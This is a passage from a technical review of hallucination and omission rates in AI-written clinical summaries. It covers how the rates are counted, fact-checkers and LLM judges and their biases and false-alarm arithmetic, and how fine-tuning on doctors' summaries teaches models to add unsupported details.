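Inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a summary that the next doctor acts on. Asgari and colleagues also found the most major hallucinations there. Omissions were most common in the physical examination (20% of GPT-4's summaries) and in the history of the current complaint (10%). A doctor checking a draft therefore has to look for inaccurate or invented statements in the plan and missing findings in the physical examination.

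A senior emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean was 0.57, which lies between no harm and passing distress or inconvenience. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning that they could cause permanent harm:

- GPT-4 filled a gap in the note with "vertigo, likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine.
- It left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for a suspected stroke.
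- It left out a measurement of the pressure inside the eye.

The low mean suggests that the typical error is minor, but patients are harmed by the rare serious ones, and a sample of 100 visits can contain only a few of those. The scores also rest on one physician's opinion. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Multiplying these by the number of errors of each type (10, 64 and 48) shows that omissions account for about 61% of the total harm score. Omissions also made up most of the potential harm in the Tortus study, although people usually quote a hallucination rate.

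### From sentences to summaries

A small error rate per sentence can produce a large error rate per summary. If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing a hallucination, and sentences are independent of each other, the chance that *n* sentences are all free of hallucinations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1.47%, the result depends heavily on length:

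| Sentences in the summary | Chance of at least one hallucination |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 30 | 36% |
| 100 | 77% |

The notes in the Tortus study averaged 29 sentences, so roughly a third of them would have contained a hallucination. That is close to the 42% in San Francisco, which is based on 100 summaries and has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The same arithmetic applies to GPT-4's 5% rate on the very short summaries in the Stanford study.

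Errors in different sentences are not independent. A model that misunderstands a diagnosis may repeat the mistake in the assessment and again in the plan, and a confusing consultation may cause several errors at once. When errors cluster, fewer notes contain any. The 191 hallucinated sentences could have affected at most 191 of the 450 notes (42%), but only about 48 (11%) if each affected note had four.

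The workflow that began by extracting facts produced 54 hallucinations in just 25 notes, so the published counts show some clustering. Treating that experiment separately from the other 17 lowers the expected share of notes with hallucinations from 35% to about 31%.

The near match between 36% and 42% is also partly coincidence, because the San Francisco summaries were probably shorter than 30 sentences. At 15 words per sentence, a 235-word summary has about 16 sentences, so 48 hallucinations in 100 summaries come to about 3 per 100 sentences, twice the rate in the Tortus study. Without the 15 filled gaps, the rate is about 2 per 100 sentences.

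Differences in the task could explain the rest. A mock consultation contains everything the note needs, including the plan, whereas a real emergency note may leave out follow-up, which the model may then make up. The error rate also depends on what counts as a sentence. Several of the Tortus prompts specified bullet points and single words instead of sentences. If annotators counted each bullet as a sentence, the same text would have more units and therefore a lower error rate.

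Asgari and colleagues defined hallucination more broadly than Williams and colleagues. They included notes that contradict the transcript, which Williams and colleagues counted separately as inaccuracies. Under the broader definition, the San Francisco rate would be between 42% and 52% of summaries, depending on how many had both kinds of error.

### Why omissions are harder to count

An annotator can usually settle whether a statement is a hallucination by looking for it in the source. To count omissions, the annotator must also judge which missing details matter, because a good summary leaves out most of the source. GPT-4, for example, cut the typical San Francisco note from about 800 words to 235.

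The residents in San Francisco had no list of required facts and used their own judgment. They counted a missing drug test result, positive for cocaine, as an omission, but noted that it was "not extremely relevant". They also counted missing normal findings, such as an unremarkable abdominal examination, which another doctor might have chosen to leave out. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the right level of detail depends on who is discharging the patient.

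Before any discussion, the residents agreed on 95.8% of judgments about inaccuracies, 93.6% about hallucinations and 91.9% about omissions. These rates appear to count every part of every summary, and most parts had no error to disagree about, which raises the rates. The residents disagreed about omissions in roughly 8% of the parts they checked, and they eventually recorded an omission in about 6% of the parts in GPT-4's summaries. Disagreements were therefore at least as common as omissions, and the final 47% depends heavily on how the residents resolved those disagreements.

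Deciding in advance what a summary must contain makes the count less subjective. Das and colleagues looked for three things in summaries of hospital records: the reasons for admission, the important events of the stay and the follow-up. In one example, they allowed each model 1,000 characters. Gemma2 used 505 and Llama used 617, yet both left out the repeat liver tests the patient needed, so the length limit doesn't explain the omission. A fixed list can still miss an unusual detail that matters for one patient.

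The 3.45% omission rate in the Tortus study is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all the sentences in the transcripts, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain. GPT-4 must have omitted a higher share of the relevant sentences, but the study doesn't report how many were relevant. The omission rate can't be compared directly with the 1.47% hallucination rate, which is a share of the sentences in the much shorter notes. In absolute numbers, GPT-4 omitted nine sentences for every one it hallucinated.

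A study at a hospital in Kyoto found almost the reverse. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied the Tortus categories to 11 summaries and found 19 hallucinations but only one omission. The model may have left out very little. However, the two raters, who also wrote the paper, describe comparing each statement in the summary with the medical record. This method can find invented facts but can miss omitted ones, because the summary contains no statement about them to check. The same categories can therefore produce very different counts if annotators apply them differently.

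### What a published rate has to come with

Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026), in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, give the range of reported hallucination rates in medical summaries as 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure is the share of sentences with hallucinations in the Tortus study, which corresponds to hallucinations in about a third of notes. Khoruzhaya and colleagues don't say what the upper figure measures or which study it comes from, so the range doesn't show that some systems are 40 times as accurate as others. They credit the range to the review by Bednarczyk and colleagues, but neither number appears in it.

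Other studies have found rates higher than 61.6%. In Kyoto, nine of the 11 summaries (82%) contained at least one error, although with so few summaries the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. A study of GPT-4o and Llama-3 by Mendel, a clinical AI company, found a hallucination in almost every summary, according to MDedge. Its broad definition included statements that were too general compared with the source, as Clinical Trials Arena reported in *Hallucinations in AI generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. But some of the errors were serious, such as "no known drug allergies" for a patient who had drug allergies.

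The definition of hallucination can change the rate as much as the choice of unit can. Das and colleagues count the omission of key details as a type of hallucination. If Williams and colleagues had counted omissions and inaccuracies as hallucinations, their rate for the same 100 summaries would have been 67% instead of 42%. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% in summaries of procedures to remove clots from the brain's arteries. Nearly half of those hallucinations gave the wrong side for the blood vessel. Williams and colleagues would have called such an error an inaccuracy if the original report gave the correct side.

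A hallucination rate should also be reported with an omission rate. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, which used Irish intensive-care records, only GPT-4 produced hallucinations (four in all), but its summaries were more comprehensive than those by ChatGPT and Llama 2. Ranking the models by hallucinations alone would put GPT-4 last and ignore that difference.

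Studies also differ in what they count as a major error. Just over half of the hallucinations in Kyoto were major, compared with 44% in the Tortus study. But Nakano and Imura counted an error as major if it could cause problems in managing the patient, including rehabilitation planning and handover, so the risk to patients may differ even though the percentages are similar.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues wrote their checklist to make such studies easier to compare. It has 24 items, and several would help with the problems above. It asks researchers to:

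- publish their full prompts
- have at least two independent experts review the summaries
- report how far the experts agreed
- justify the number of summaries
- give margins of error where possible
- explain how they detected hallucinations

Of the 216 publications the team reviewed, 98% cited no reporting standard. The team judged 89% to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the papers described their prompts, model versions or evaluation methods poorly.

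The checklist is a first version, and nobody tried it on real papers before publication. Eleven experts from a single country agreed on it in face-to-face meetings, where junior members may have deferred to senior ones. The item on hallucinations covers detection methods and thresholds, but researchers don't have to state whether their rate is a share of sentences, facts or whole summaries. People counting by hand most need guidance on this point.

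## Checking summaries with software and other language models

Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors annotate 450 notes by hand, which no hospital could do for every summary it produces. Software is much faster, and most of it uses one of two designs. A fact-checker splits the summary into atomic claims (the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own), searches the patient's record for evidence and labels each claim. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the whole summary with its source notes and grades it against a rubric.

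### Checking each claim against the record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a fact-checker that they built at Stanford for summaries of hospital stays. It works in five steps:

1. Software cuts the summary into passages of up to about 100 words. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, rewrites each passage as atomic claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock."
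2. The same model breaks the notes in the patient's record into facts, and a database stores each fact with the date and type of its note.
3. For each claim, the software searches the database for facts with similar meaning or wording. A second model ranks the results, and the software keeps the top 50 at most.
4. Llama compares the claim with these facts, labels it and gives a reason. "Supported" means that the record fully backs the claim, "not supported" that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" that the record doesn't mention it.
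5. The software reports the percentage of claims with each label.

VeriFact checked 30 claims from one summary, about a man with an infected bile duct. It labelled two of them "not supported". One was about septic shock, and it got that label because the nurses had written that the man was intubated for a procedure. The other was about a history of heart muscle disease. VeriFact labelled a claim that he had been vomiting "not addressed".

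The team tested VeriFact on two summaries for each of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the original by a hospital doctor and a new one by Llama. They split both into atomic claims and, separately, into whole sentences, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the team used the majority label as the correct answer. The first round of labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label.

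| Summary and unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's, atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Llama's, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor's, atomic claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Doctor's, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, because its 92.7% agreement with the clinicians' majority label is higher than the 88.5% agreement between clinicians. But the first figure is for sentences and the second is for atomic claims, and it is easier to agree with a majority than with one other person, who may be wrong. If each clinician chose the right label with probability *p*, and their errors rarely coincided, two clinicians would agree about *p*² of the time. Agreement of 88.5% then implies that each clinician was right about 94% of the time on atomic claims,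 compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. On sentences, the same calculation gives 92%, about the same as VeriFact.

The clinicians' labels are least reliable for unsupported claims. Among claims from Llama's summaries that at least one of the three clinicians labelled "not supported", agreement was only 34%. A two-to-one split gives 33%, so the clinicians were rarely unanimous that a claim lacked support.

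VeriFact had several weaknesses:

- It depends on finding the right evidence. In one of the best setups, agreement on Llama's claims was 71% when the model saw five facts per claim and 89% when it saw 50. If the search misses the relevant note, a true claim looks unsupported.
- It often confused "not supported" with "not addressed". Merging the two labels raised agreement on the doctors' atomic claims from 64.9% to 79.2%. Those summaries contained information from outside the available notes, as a draft would after a doctor had edited it.
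- Splitting can create errors. One of Llama's summaries listed several tests and said that they showed no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eye. The model turned this into a claim that an ultrasound of the heart had ruled out the eye infection. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, call splitting a core component of checking facts, so errors at this step affect any checker of this design.
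- It treats the record as true. A mistake in an old note stays in the database even if a later note corrects it.

The study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released the final data in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, with 13,070 statements and verdicts from newer models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) give the published agreement figure as 93.2% in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*.

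### Grading the whole summary

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) is a rubric for summaries that combine several notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a panel of physicians, data scientists and software developers adapted it from an older rubric for notes written by physicians. The panel worked with the University of Wisconsin and Epic, which sells electronic record systems. Eight of its nine items have a scale from 1 to 5: cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct and synthesized. The ninth is for marking whether the summary contains stigmatizing language.

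The items on accuracy and thoroughness cover the errors that matter most here:

| Score | Accurate | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement can be traced to the notes | No relevant omissions |
| 4 | A statement has the wrong source or timing, but the diagnosis and treatment are right | Omits details that are useful but need no action |
| 3 | A statement from the notes appears in the wrong context, or is too specific | Omits one fact that calls for action |
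| 2 | One major error | Omits one fact that calls for action and several useful details |
| 1 | Several major errors | Omits more than one fact that calls for action |

The accuracy score combines hallucinations with inaccuracies, which the rubric calls fabrications and falsifications. A summary loses no points for repeating a clinician's mistake.

To test the rubric, the team had GPT-4o and two smaller open models summarise the notes of 200 patients, and requested errors in many of the prompts so that quality would vary. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, which took about ten minutes each. The intraclass correlation for the average of five raters was 0.867 overall, 0.791 for accuracy and 0.793 for thoroughness. The formula used earlier for the Stanford readers gives an agreement between single physicians of about 0.57 overall and 0.43 for each of the two items, so one physician's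 accuracy score is fairly noisy.

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, then gave language models the same notes, summaries and rubric, and told them the specialty of the doctor who would read each summary. They kept 40 of the 200 summaries for testing and compared each model's median score over seven runs with the physicians' median:

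| Judge | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.803 | 0.818 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.698 | – |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.004 | 0.560 |

Evaluations by OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, agreed most closely with those of the physicians. An evaluation took the model 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, compared with ten minutes and an estimated $50 for a physician. Fine-tuning greatly improved the small Llama model, but it still didn't match the larger ones.

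The correlation of 0.818 is limited evidence that o3-mini can catch false statements. It pools the different items, so good agreement on citations could hide poor agreement on accuracy. Many of the test summaries were also deliberately bad, and telling those from good ones is easier than finding a single error in an otherwise sound summary. This form of the correlation also measures consistency and ignores any constant difference between scorers, so a judge that scored every summary exactly one point above the physicians would get a perfect 1. The scores from o3-mini were usually either the same as the physicians' or one point higher.

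On November 25, 2026, UW Health announced that hospitals could get the judge for free from Epic's open-source repository, whether or not they use Epic's records. According to the announcement, which WisBusiness published as *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026), the tool flags inadequate summaries. A hospital that relies on those flags would need to allow for inflated scores, perhaps by reviewing every summary that scores below 5 for accuracy.

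### When an inference counts as a hallucination

Studies differ on whether to accept inferences, such as the earlier example of inferring deep vein thrombosis from a clot in the popliteal vein. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The team at the company Augnito had a model write visit notes from 100 consultations, then checked the notes with two versions of an LLM judge. The first marked as a hallucination anything not stated directly in the conversation. The second accepted paraphrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and it could look up medical terms and drug names in a database.

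| Checker | Mean hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Literal judge | 35.2% |
| Judge that accepts inferences | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

Some of the drop comes from correcting the literal judge's obvious mistakes. The team lists ten verdicts from one consultation that the second judge reversed, and half concern wording. The literal judge had rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient used the brand name Zestril. Few researchers would call either a hallucination, so the 26-point gap overstates how much depends on clinical inference.

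The argument for accepting inferences is that a system trained to avoid them all would write less useful notes. Doctors write "heartburn on lying down" to record a likely diagnosis, not to transcribe what was said. In the same consultation, the patient was allergic to penicillin, and the note said to avoid penicillin if a test for stomach bacteria came back positive. The doctor had not said this, but it follows from the allergy and could prevent harm.

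The case for a literal rule is that the next reader needs to know what the doctor concluded. This doctor said only "We'll need to do some tests", ordered them and prescribed a drug to protect the stomach. The note listed "Peptic ulcer disease" as a diagnosis, without "possible" or "suspected". The second judge accepted the diagnosis as a valid inference. An ulcer was a reasonable suspicion, but a later doctor could read the note and think it was established.

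The second judge also accepted a suggestion to consider referring the patient to a specialist, though the doctor never mentioned a referral. Vachhani and colleagues defend the suggestion as standard care. Williams and colleagues counted such invented follow-up as hallucination, so a lenient judge could have made GPT-4 look much safer in their study.

The patient had smoked "for about fifteen years", but the published note gives a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and the patient never said how much he smoked. The invented quantity matters because doctors use pack-years to decide who should be screened for lung cancer. This error is subtler because it looks like a translation into medical language.

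Vachhani and colleagues argue that their judge still catches real fabrications. Their examples are a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the note they publish. The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weak evidence, because the team compares only average rates. The averages would be just as close if the judge flagged nine claims in a hundred and the annotators flagged ten different ones. Counting inferences separately would be safer, because it would show readers both the literal rate and the lenient one.

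### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even a good checker raises many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose that 3% of claims are false. The checker has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of false claims, and a specificity of 97%, meaning that it passes 97% of true ones. For 1,000 claims, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 27 | 3 | 30 |
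| True claims | 29 | 941 | 970 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 5.6% of claims, nearly twice the true error rate, and only 48% of its flags are correct. Llama's summaries in the VeriFact study typically had 28 atomic claims. A doctor reading summaries of that length would see about three flags for every two summaries.

A test of answers to cardiology questions found a similar share. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags and classes 284 (47%) as true hallucinations and 235 as the checker's own errors. Most of the rest were differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

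The flagged rate can be corrected if the checker's sensitivity and specificity are known. Flags come from two places, the false claims that the checker catches and the true claims that it wrongly rejects:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0561 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0261 / 0.87, or 3%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests.

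When errors are rare, a small mistake in the specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the specificity were 95% instead of 97%, the same flagged rate would give a true rate of 0.7%. At 94%, the formula would give a negative rate. Measuring a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 true claims that people have checked by hand, and a hospital would have to repeat the work for its own notes. The formula corrects only the overall rate and can't identify which flags are wrong.

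Uncorrected rates make models look more alike than they are. With the same checker, a model with 1% false claims would have 3.9% of its claims flagged, and a model with 3% would have 5.6% flagged. The second model makes false claims at three times the rate of the first, but its flagged rate would be less than 50% higher. As summaries improve, a larger share of the flags is also wrong. If 1% of claims were false, only 23% of the flags would be right.

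### Judges that favor machine-written text

The calculation assumes that a checker judges every kind of text equally well. That assumption failed when Pakull and colleagues tested six open models as judges of German clinical texts from a university hospital. In one task, the judges chose between a discharge summary written by a person and one written by a model. The experts preferred the human summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%. gpt-oss-120b, the judge that agreed best with the experts, chose the model's summary in 33.7%.

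Swapping the order of the two summaries also changed between 17% and 34% of the choices, depending on the judge. With all six judges, these changes favored the model's summary more often than the human one. A study that used such a judge to compare AI with clinicians would therefore overstate the AI's quality.

Pakull and colleagues conclude that the judges favor surface features common to machine-written text. Another possible cause is that models favor their own writing, but Qwen3-235B, which wrote the discharge summaries and was also a judge, favored them less than other judges did. If surface features are the cause, using a judge from a different company would not remove the bias. Judges might also favor a fluent chat model over a small fine-tuned one that has learned a radiologist's clipped style.

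Croxford and colleagues found no sign of self-preference in the Wisconsin data. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians about equally well whichever model had written the summary, and it often gave its own summaries lower scores than Mixtral gave them. However, Mixtral generally scored leniently, so those lower scores don't show that GPT-4o scored its own summaries harshly.

A language model that checks summaries can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them, even if it isn't biased towards that model's output. In the original VeriFact experiment, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and checked them. If it misread an abbreviation while writing, it could misread it again while checking and label the false claim "supported". The checker would then be least sensitive to the errors that the summariser tends to make. Tests with planted errors, as in the Wisconsin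 data, may not reveal this weakness.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Croxford and colleagues had several copies of o3-mini discuss each summary, and agreement with the physicians fell from 0.818 to 0.768. In one case, two copies gave a summary 5 for organization and a third adopted their score. The physicians' median was 3, and o3-mini on its own had also given a 3 after flagging a statement with the wrong timing.

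Pakull and colleagues also tested whether language-model judges could find errors in letters to cancer patients. The most sensitive setup missed 10% of the major and critical errors (margin of error 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. The least sensitive setup missed 87%. Gpt-oss-120b tended to score the accuracy of medical report summaries higher than the experts did. They recommend using such judges to select summaries for human review, not to approve them. They tested only open models in German, so commercial models may do better.

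### Why omissions are harder to find

VeriFact checks only the claims in a summary, so it can't find omissions, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge. Checking each claim in the record against the summary could find them, but it could also raise many false alarms. The typical patient in the VeriFact data had 25 notes averaging 375 words, or about 9,400 words in all. If notes contain atomic claims at the same density as Llama's summaries, that is about 1,600 claims, many of them repeated, for a summary with room for 28. Nearly all the omitted claims are left out for good reason, and a checker that wrongly flagged 3% of them would raise nearly 50 false alarms per summary.

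The software therefore has to identify which facts matter, as human annotators do. Croxford and colleagues' earlier review defines an omission as information that a medical professional would have included. PDSQI-9 provides a more concrete test, which is whether the reader would need to act on the missing information. For example, leaving out a specialist's recommendation that the family doctor arrange a bone-density scan is a serious omission, but leaving out a scan the specialist has already ordered is a minor one.

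Language-model judges can check summaries for omissions because they also read the notes, but the results so far are uneven. In the Wisconsin study, o3-mini's thoroughness scores were closer to the physicians' scores than GPT-4o's were. In the German study, gpt-oss-120b scored thoroughness lower than the experts did, apparently because it lowered its scores for omissions that they considered acceptable. When the models in the German study had to choose the more complete of two discharge summaries, their agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.51 among the experts.

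## Factual errors in small fine-tuned models and large general ones

Few studies have counted factual errors in summaries that a fine-tuned open model and a large general model wrote from the same notes. In the most direct comparison, GPT-4 hallucinated about a quarter as often as a fine-tuned Llama 2. But a company that develops medical models reported that physicians found its 8-billion-parameter model more factual than GPT-4o. Neither study included FLAN-T5, so whether their results apply to it depends on what caused the differences.

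### Hallucinations in summaries for patients

Hospital patients often go home with written instructions that explain what happened to them and what to do next. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had language models write these instructions from the brief hospital course, the part of the record that describes the stay. The notes came from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The hospital courses averaged 552 words, and the doctors' instructions averaged 113.

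The team adapted three models in different ways:

- The Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED) is a sequence-to-sequence model that can take in 16,000 tokens. Its large version has about half a billion parameters. The team trained all of its weights on tens of thousands of examples.
- The team fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100 examples with LoRA.
- GPT-4 received five examples in its prompt, or none.

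Marking errors by hand took so long that the team counted them only for Llama 2 and GPT-4. Each model summarised the same 20 notes twice, once with the doctors' original examples and once with examples in which the team had removed or replaced every unsupported statement. GPT-4 also did the task without examples. Two final-year medical students who worked in a hospital marked the errors separately, without knowing which model had written each summary, and then agreed on a final list. They accepted general advice such as "take your medications as prescribed", but any fact about the patient had to be in the hospital course.

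| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100, as written | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100, cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 5, as written | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4 | 5, cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Other studies found that longer summaries omit less but contain more hallucinations. Here, GPT-4's summaries were over 50% longer than Llama 2's but had fewer omissions and hallucinations, so GPT-4 did not avoid hallucinations simply by writing less. Its errors also looked less serious. With the original examples, 16 of Llama 2's 52 hallucinations were medical conditions that the note did not support, compared with only two of GPT-4's 14. Most of GPT-4's other 12 were given a general label for unsupported wording.

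Twenty notes are a small sample, and before discussion both students had marked only 59% of the hallucinations on the final list. Even so, the gap between the two models is too large to put down to chance. But Llama 2 70B has 26 times as many parameters as FLAN-T5, so the count doesn't directly show how often a 2.7-billion-parameter model would hallucinate.

LED is closer to FLAN-T5 in size and design. The students marked the hallucinations in each model's summaries of the same 20 notes, then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source. LED's median was 3, Llama 2's was 4 after training on examples that the team had cleaned and polished, and GPT-4 did significantly better than both. The order was reversed on automatic scores, with a ROUGE-L of 29.9 for LED, 26.2 for Llama 2 and 22.0 for GPT-4 with five examples. LED therefore matched the doctors' wording best but was the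 least faithful to the notes. FLAN-T5 was most competitive with GPT-4 on BLEU, which also measures matching words, so that result is weak evidence of its accuracy.

### How training examples teach a model to invent

The doctors' own instructions contained even more unsupported statements than Llama 2's. The students found 286 such statements in 100 of the doctors' instructions. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that these are usually not mistakes. A doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, that is in another part of the record, or that changed just before the patient left. For example, a doctor who tells a patient to take antibiotics for five more days probably prescribed them.

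A model that trains on these examples sees the instruction but not the prescription. Suppose that 100 hospital courses describe pneumonia and say nothing about antibiotics after discharge, and that 40 of the doctors' summaries tell the patient to continue them at home. Nothing in the notes distinguishes those 40 patients from the other 60. If the model gives the instruction a probability *p*, its average training loss at that point is

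*L*(*p*) = −0.4 ln *p* − 0.6 ln(1 − *p*)

Training adjusts the weights to minimize this loss. The slope of the curve, −0.4/*p* + 0.6/(1 − *p*), is zero at *p* = 0.4, so the model learns to give the instruction a 40% probability for every such patient. Faithfulness would require a probability near zero, but the loss grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, because each of the 40 summaries that contain the instruction adds a huge amount to the loss.

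If 60 of the doctors had written the instruction, the best value of *p* would be 0.6. A model that always picks the most likely continuation would add the instruction every time, including for patients who had finished their antibiotics in hospital. Removing the unsupported instructions from the examples helps because it lowers the best value of *p* to zero, whereas more training of the same kind only brings the model closer to the doctors' average habit.

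The experiment fits this explanation. Cleaning the examples cut Llama 2's hallucinations from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, a drop equal to a little over half the gap between it and GPT-4 with the original examples. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to seven. Contradictions of the note went from three to four, as expected if they come from misreading the note instead of imitating the examples. The number of missing key facts hardly changed, so the model had not become more accurate just by including less.

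The size of the effect is uncertain. The drop of 1.05 would have a margin of error of about 1.4 if the two sets of 20 summaries were independent, but both sets summarise the same notes, so the true margin is probably narrower. GPT-4's drop from 0.70 to 0.40 is a change from only 14 hallucinations to eight, and Hegselmann and colleagues call it marginal.

GPT-4 was probably less sensitive because five examples in a prompt don't change its weights. It mostly kept its own way of summarising. By contrast, LED was trained on about 21,000 examples, and it got the same median rating for consistency as the doctors' original instructions. But LED adds details because doctors often do, without the knowledge a doctor usually has that they are true.

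Cleaning also leaves some invented details. In one published example, the summaries from both versions of Llama 2 included an instruction to continue antibiotics at home, which was not in the note. The summary from the version with the original examples also included an instruction to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose not given in the note. Hegselmann and colleagues regard nearly all of these additions as reasonable advice. That seems too generous for the metformin instruction, since a patient might well follow it.

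A hospital could instead give the model the information the doctors had, such as the medication list or earlier scans. The source would then support the same sentence in the reference, and the model could learn when to write it. This leaves the references unchanged but needs a longer context, and it can't supply facts that nobody recorded.

### Stroke reports with missing details

*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* shows what fine-tuned models do when the source is incomplete. The study used 1,900 German clot-removal reports from the Charité hospital in Berlin for LoRA fine-tuning and another 100 for testing. The models wrote the impression from the findings. A second-year radiology resident compared the summaries from the four best models with the findings, and consulted a senior neuroradiologist when a summary differed from the original.

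| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | BioMistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a hallucination (of 100) | 25 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| Summaries that named the correct side (of 100) | 38 | 49 | 48 | 48 |
| Summaries that gave a number of catheter passes (of 100) | 38 | 38 | 44 | 56 |
| Of those, correct | 21 | 29 | 21 | 23 |
| Complications and similar details reported correctly (of 53) | 4 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

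The hallucination rate alone overstates how well these models performed. Fewer than half of the summaries named the correct side of the brain, because many gave no side.

Catheter passes are the surgeon's attempts to pull out the clot. An impression should state how many there were, but the findings did not always include the number. Gemma 2 gave a number more often than the other models and was right less than half the time. Training on incomplete sources would produce this pattern, because the model learns to include a number in the impression even when the findings don't contain one. Mistral gave fewer numbers and got more of them right.

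In one example, the patient had a small bleed during the procedure that stopped on its own. The models left it out and stated that there had been no complications, which gives a doctor reading the summary no reason to look for a bleed. Most impressions presumably report an uneventful procedure, so a fine-tuned model may write the usual phrase even when it doesn't apply.

The study did not include a large general model, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would have done better. The 23–25% figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-4, whose emergency summaries were much longer. The Berlin models also had disadvantages that have little to do with fine-tuning. The prompt explained in detail how to grade blood flow but included no example summary, and the team compressed all the models to 4 bits, which may have made them somewhat less accurate.

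### Physicians who preferred the smaller model

Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, reported the strongest result in favor of a small model. They compared GPT-4o with an 8-billion-parameter medical model on about 125 summarisation cases and similar numbers of cases for three kinds of question answering. Doctors wrote all the cases from scratch, so neither model could have seen them in training. Physicians compared the outputs without knowing which model had produced each.

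| Summarisation | Preferred the 8B model | Preferred GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 47% | 25% |
| Clinical relevance | 48% | 25% |
| Conciseness | 42% | 25% |

The physicians rated another 22% of the pairs as equal on factuality. They could also reject both summaries, which presumably accounts for the remaining 6%.

The paper comes from John Snow Labs, the company that trained the winning model. This makes the raters' independence more important, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Kocaman and colleagues describe the raters inconsistently. They call the physicians employees of the company in one passage, but outside contractors with no earlier exposure to the models in others. They also describe a panel of three in one place and mention four medical professionals in another. They suggest that future studies use fully independent teams.

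Low agreement between the physicians is a bigger problem. In a sample that included other tasks as well as summaries, the intraclass correlation for a single rater on factuality was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the formula, so one physician's choice barely predicted another's. If one summary had contained a clear false statement, several physicians should have noticed it and preferred the other. Two weeks later, the same physicians repeated about 83% of their own choices. Because they were fairly consistent individually but disagreed with each other, their choices seem to reflect differences in taste more than detection of the same errors.

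The study also defined factuality as accuracy and consistency with established medical knowledge, which isn't the standard that matters for a summary. A summary can meet that definition and still say the patient had a plausible test that nobody ordered. Like the Stanford readers' ratings, preferences don't give an error rate.

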